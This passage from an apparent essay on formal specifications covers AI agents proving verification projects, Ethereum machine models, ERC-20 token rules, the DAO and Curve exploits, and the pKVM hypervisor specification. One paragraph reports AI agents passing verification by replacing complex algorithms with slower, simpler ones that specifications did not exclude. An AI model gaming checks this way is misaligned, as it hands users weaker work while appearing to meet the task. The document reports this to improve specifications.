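The successful runs support this. Agents completed a project 82 times across both versions of the test, one of which also supplied the code. In 80 of those cases, at least two specifications relied on the same lemma. Specifications that needed longer chains of lemmas were also proved less often. When a specification needed no supporting lemmas in one of GPT-5.5's successful proofs, other runs that wrote their own code proved it 84% of the time, compared with 51% when it needed a chain of four or more.

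Some of the weaker agents were still writing proofs when time ran out, so a longer limit might have helped them. Newer models may also do better. Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra has little difficulty connecting low-level database code to its specification, though the proofs remain expensive.

In five cases, agents made a project easier to prove by replacing a complicated algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one. The new code met every specification because none of them ruled out the slower method. Adding limits on running time to the specifications, like CSLib's limit on comparisons, could prevent this.

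Ye and colleagues also let agents prove that a specification was impossible to meet, or that the supplied code violated it. These proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed while preparing the projects. They cannot expose a specification that is possible to meet but describes the wrong behavior, so people still reviewed every specification by hand.

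## Programs that need their own specification: smart contracts and a hypervisor

Libraries can define a hash table or a consistency guarantee once because many programs need the same behavior from it. But programs that run on the same machine and use the same components can have different purposes. Smart contracts are a clear example, since they have more in common than most programs do. A *smart contract* is a program that its author publishes on a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep in agreement. It can hold money and pay it out automatically, and its mistakes are usually irreversible.

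### One machine model for every contract

Contracts on the Ethereum blockchain run on the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), a stack machine much like WebAssembly's. *KEVM* (Hildenbrandt, Saxena and colleagues, 2018) defines the whole machine in K, a framework that generates both an interpreter and a proof tool from one set of rules. In the EVM, dividing by zero gives zero, whereas in WebAssembly it stops the program. Other rules make whole numbers wrap around at 2²⁵⁶, let one contract call another, and charge for each step in *gas*. Users pay for gas in advance, and a program stops when it runs out, so every program ends.

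KEVM passed all 40,683 of Ethereum's official tests of the virtual machine and a second official set of 22,955. It had 2,644 lines, compared with 4,588 for the C++ reference implementation. Two developers worked on it lightly for two months, then four worked heavily for three. They found mistakes in the Yellow Paper, the machine's semi-formal description. Under the paper's rules for one kind of call between contracts, the caller could choose how much gas was available, which would have made gas nearly unlimited.

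Other people have built on this model. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2018) turned KEVM into a verifier and used it on several high-profile contracts. But Ethereum, like RISC-V, now has competing models. Nethermind's *How We Formalized Ethereum Execution* (2026) describes one written in Lean with funding from the Ethereum Foundation.

*Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (Baek, 2026) uses another Lean model to verify eight contracts already on the blockchain. The model passes all 34,205 official test cases for the versions of Ethereum in use since May 2025. Baek derived a formula from the model for how much gas a withdrawal from one of the contracts uses, and the formula matched all 3,748 real withdrawals it was compared with. The eight contracts share the model and about 37,000 lines of Lean for reasoning about EVM code. Another 199,000 lines, including proofs, are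 specific to individual contracts.

### What a token standard leaves open

Many contracts issue *tokens*, which can represent a currency or shares in a fund. The ERC-20 standard gives tokens a common interface, so wallets and exchanges can handle any of them. Its functions report balances, transfer tokens, and let owners set an *allowance*, the amount someone else may spend on their behalf.

A formal version of ERC-20 can serve many tokens, but someone first has to settle what the standard's prose leaves open. Roșu (2017), in *ERC20-K*, found it unclear what compliance with the standard meant, so he wrote 13 formal rules with more than 60 tests. Transfers alone need four cases, because a transfer can succeed or fail and the recipient can be someone else or the sender. To see why it matters who the recipient is, suppose Ann has 10 tokens and sends herself 4. A faulty program might read both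 balances as 10, write 6 for the sender, and then write 14 for the recipient, leaving Ann with 4 more tokens than she started with.

Hildenbrandt and colleagues tested whether one specification could cover two tokens. They wrote the specification for HackerGold, whose transfer function had once contained `=+` where the programmer meant `+=`, so someone with 5 tokens who received 3 more ended up with 3 instead of 8. Auditors had judged the code secure, and the tests missed the mistake because the first transfer to an empty account worked. Even after the programmers fixed this, the token wrongly refused transfers of zero, so the specification had to exclude zero transfers.

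The second token came from a different programming language and compiler. To reuse the specification, Hildenbrandt and colleagues had to

- change the amount of gas,
- remove the exception for transfers of zero, and
- change what happens when the sender has too few tokens. HackerGold returned "false", while the second token stopped with an error, and ERC-20 allows both.

The changes were small partly because the specification identified each function by its name and arguments, not by its position in the compiled code.

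Tokens can also have policies that ERC-20 users may not expect. Baek proved that 3Crv, a token of the exchange Curve, lets the contract that issues it move anyone's tokens without an allowance. Owners also can't change an allowance from one nonzero value to another without first setting it to zero. A program that relies only on the general rules of ERC-20 could fail with this token.

### A lending contract's own rule

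Consider an invented contract that lends coins, which are ERC-20 tokens, to people who deposit ether, Ethereum's currency, as security. For a user u, let c(u) be the ether deposited and d(u) the coins owed, and let p be the price of one ether in coins. The lenders want every loan to have security worth at least one and a half times the debt. The rule is that every successful loan or withdrawal must end with

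2 × c(u) × p ≥ 3 × d(u).

If Ann deposits 3 ether at a price of 100 coins, she can borrow 200 coins, since 2 × 3 × 100 = 3 × 200. She cannot then withdraw 1 ether, because the left side would fall to 400 while the right side stayed at 600.

Suppose the programmer checks this condition when someone borrows but forgets to check it when someone withdraws. Ann borrows 200 coins, withdraws all 3 ether and never repays the loan. The EVM executes every instruction correctly. The coin contract moves 200 coins from the lending contract's balance to Ann's, as ERC-20 requires, and ERC-20 has no rules about ether deposits. Both the correct contract and the faulty one satisfy the two shared specifications, so those specifications cannot imply the lending rule.

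Even this small rule depends on decisions that only the contract's owners can make. They chose the factor of one and a half and must choose where the price comes from. If the price falls to 80, Ann's loan breaks the inequality without anyone calling the contract, so the owners must also decide what happens then. The rule does not guarantee that Ann may repay a loan in that state. It also allows a contract that rejects every request, which would never make a bad loan but would keep everyone's ether forever. Another rule should therefore ensure that people who owe nothing can withdraw their deposits.

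The choices that ERC-20 leaves open make the lending contract harder to verify. Suppose Ann tries to repay her loan with more coins than she has, and the coin's contract returns "false". If the lending contract ignores that result, it cancels her debt without receiving anything. If the coin's contract stopped with an error instead, the same lending code would be safe.

Real exchanges have the same problem. Uniswap V2 lets people trade two tokens against a common pool, whose owners hold pool tokens as shares. If the pool contains r₀ and r₁ of the two tokens and there are T shares, one of the properties that Baek proved is that

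√(r₀ × r₁) / T

never falls while there are shares, provided Uniswap takes no protocol fee. (A second version allows for that fee.) Suppose the pool holds 100 of one token and 400 of the other, with 200 shares, so the value is 1. A trader adds 100 of the first token. After a trading fee of 0.3%, the pool pays out about 199.7 of the second, leaving 200 and 200.3, and the value rises slightly above 1.0007.

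This proof needs an assumption about the balances that the tokens report, because the pool has no other source for them. A token that automatically shrinks everyone's balance can break this assumption, and Baek did not prove that any real token satisfies it.

Uniswap's specification is of little use to an exchange that sets prices differently, but the same code runs in 524,109 trading pairs. In the cost model, reusing a program spreads the cost of its custom specification over every deployment, even when no other program can use that specification.

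### Losses that the standard did not prevent

The DAO was an investment fund whose contract implemented ERC-20. In 2016, an attacker took ether that Hildenbrandt and colleagues value at $150 million. The attack used *re-entrancy*. Sending ether to a contract runs that contract's code, which can call the sender back before the sender has finished. The DAO paid departing members before reducing their balances, so the attacker's code could withdraw the same money again. The fault lay outside the token functions, in code that broke the fund's own rule that members could take out only their share. ERC-20 has no such rule.

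Stating the rule in the source code may not be enough. In July 2023, attackers took about $37 million from three Curve pools that shared one implementation. To prevent re-entrancy, the programmers had marked every function that moves money with the same lock. But a bug in the Vyper compiler gave each function a separate lock, so running one function did not block calls to the others.

Baek reproduced the attack in the EVM model with the real compiled code. The attacker starts with all 2,000 of a pool's tokens and returns 200 of them for ether. The pool reads the total supply, 2,000, and sends the ether. When the ether arrives, the attacker's code adds money to the pool and receives 106 new tokens. The interrupted function then resumes and sets the total to 2,000 − 200 = 1,800, even though the attacker now has 1,906. For a later version of the pool, built with a corrected compiler, Baek proved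 that the lock prevents such calls. The EVM model shows what each version does, but someone had to specify what the lock should prevent.

### A hypervisor with no specification to reuse

A hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one computer and keeps them apart. Google's pKVM runs virtual machines that handle sensitive data, and protects them and the Android kernel from each other. *Ghost in the Android Shell* (Memarian, Simner and colleagues, 2025) gives a specification of pKVM in ordinary C that can be run as a test oracle.

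The specification represents the hypervisor's data structures as a simpler *abstract state*, consisting mainly of maps that record memory ownership. After each request, it computes the expected new abstract state and compares it with the state of the running hypervisor. For example, the Android kernel can request to share a page of memory with pKVM. If the kernel alone owns the page, the new state must record it as shared by the kernel and borrowed by pKVM. Otherwise, the request must fail with a permission error and leave the maps unchanged. The hypervisor's code searches and updates page tables several times to share the page.

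To compute the maps, the specification has to interpret the page tables as an Arm processor would. The researchers wrote this part by hand in C, following Arm's shared definition of address translation for the configuration that Android uses, instead of reusing a formal model such as the one in Sail. The requests had no existing specification of any kind. A hypervisor that imitates processor instructions, which pKVM does not, already has a specification for that part of its work, because it should do what the processor does.

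| Part of the specification | Approximate lines of C |
|---|---|
| Requests and exceptions | 2,600 |
| Computing the abstract state | 1,300 |
| Maps and other data types | 4,500 |
| Configuration, printing, comparison and other support code | 5,600 |
| Total | 14,000 |

Another Arm hypervisor could probably reuse the maps and some of the code that reads page tables, but the 2,600 lines on requests and exceptions describe only pKVM.

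The specification is longer than pKVM's own 11,000 lines. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on programming with AI, argues that a full specification of a real application is often both longer and harder to write than the application. The pKVM case supports only the claim about length. The specification took about one person-year, compared with roughly 30 for the hypervisor, although it leaves out access to devices and some of the hardware that pKVM manages. The researchers left these out partly because the specification of the underlying architecture is complex and not entirely clear, so a better shared model could have helped.

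The work uncovered five bugs in pKVM. One allowed a malicious kernel to erase memory, and another could crash the hypervisor if the kernel changed its memory mappings at the wrong moment. The researchers found the crash by running the specification, and noticed the other four bugs while reading the code closely enough to specify it. Running the specification was more useful for correcting the specification itself, and random tests alone exposed nine errors in it.

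The specification also deliberately lets many requests report that memory has run out at any time, because the exact conditions depend on how pKVM manages its memory. A version of pKVM that always gave this answer to those requests would therefore satisfy the specification, like the hash table whose insert operation could always refuse. Ordinary tests, such as starting Android, would reveal such a serious fault.

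### Requirements that fit almost any program

Some requirements need no new specification. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod write that testers fall back on checking for crashes when they have only prose to work from. The table gives three such requirements, each with an incorrect program that satisfies it.

| Requirement | What it needs | Wrong program that passes |
|---|---|---|
| No crashes or memory errors | The rules of the language or machine | The lending contract that forgets to check withdrawals |
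| Decoding undoes encoding | A program that does both | An encryption program that returns every message unchanged |
| Same results as the old version | An old version | A faster lending contract with the same missing check |

These requirements are still worth checking, because pKVM should never crash and a program that cannot recover its own saved files is wrong. But a program can satisfy all three and still do the wrong thing.

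They can also reject a correct program. A repaired lending contract has to behave differently from the old one, so someone has to say which differences are intended. A conversion that deliberately discards detail, such as rounding, cannot be reversed for every input. Hildenbrandt and colleagues suggest changing one function in KEVM so that it reports whenever a calculation wraps around. This would reveal many mistakes, but it would also flag Uniswap's running totals of past prices, which wrap around at 2²⁵⁶ in normal use. A ban on all re-entrancy would have stopped the Curve attack, but it would also reject WETH9, which allows such calls and still keeps its balances correct.

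*The Specification Spectrum* recommends *property-based testing*, which checks a general property on thousands of random inputs, as a lighter alternative to a full specification. But the paper's sample test for a sorting function checks only that the output is in order, not that it is a permutation of the input, so even for sorting, someone has to notice which properties are missing.

### Can AI draft a new specification each time?

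If AI can write a specification for any program on demand, sharing one might no longer be worthwhile. An experiment on the pKVM hypervisor provides some evidence for this. In *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs*, Katsura, Memarian and Sewell (2026) had an AI agent write and refine specifications for a newer version of pKVM. The agent found four previously unknown bugs, some of which could leak a virtual machine's memory or corrupt the hypervisor's. Every bug the agent called serious was real, and the experiment took less than a month of human work.

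The agent did, however, start with the framework that Memarian and colleagues had built. Errors in a specification also matter less when finding bugs than when proving their absence. When a drafted specification conflicts with the code, people can examine the conflict and decide which is wrong. But if the draft contains the same mistake as the code, a proof can succeed despite it.

An AI that drafts a specification from the faulty lending contract might write that users can withdraw any amount up to their deposit. This describes the code accurately, and a proof assistant would accept a proof of it. If the AI works from a prose description instead, it may have to guess the ratio or the source of the price. In either case, someone who knows what the lenders want has to check whether the draft states their rule.

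Sharing specifications reduces how much people have to review. In another invented example, reviewing a machine model takes 40 days, reviewing the token rules takes 5, and reviewing a contract's own rules takes 5. If AI drafts all three separately for each of ten contracts, the reviews take 10 × 50 = 500 days, even if the drafting takes no time. If the contracts share the machine model and token rules, the reviews take 45 + 10 × 5 = 95 days.

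Tests can replace some of this reading, which makes it more plausible to draft machine models on demand. An AI-drafted processor model can be tested against a real processor, and an EVM model can be run on Ethereum's official tests. The lending rule has no such reference, so it still needs five days of review, whatever else the contracts share.

In Baek's project, AI agents wrote the proofs in fifteen days, building on earlier work, and Baek spent an estimated 60 to 75 hours directing them. Baek found that the main bottleneck was making sure the theorems meant what they should. An early theorem about Uniswap matched the values returned by the tokens to the wrong calls, so it could have used the wrong balances when someone redeemed their shares. Baek fixed the theorem but found no satisfactory way to rule out similar mistakes.

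Another of the eight contracts queues requests to withdraw money from Ethereum's validators, the participants who help run the network, and charges a fee for each request. Its standard calculates the fee with unlimited whole numbers, while the contract uses 256-bit numbers that can wrap around. This makes the obvious rule, that every accepted request has paid at least the standard's fee, false. Auditors had already found that the rule could fail in principle, and Baek proved that it does by constructing a case in which an accepted request pays less. The case is harmless because it involves a payment of more than 10⁴⁷ times all the ether in existence. The proof did not determine whether the theorem should use the standard's fee or the one the contract computes, so Baek had to choose, and used the contract's.
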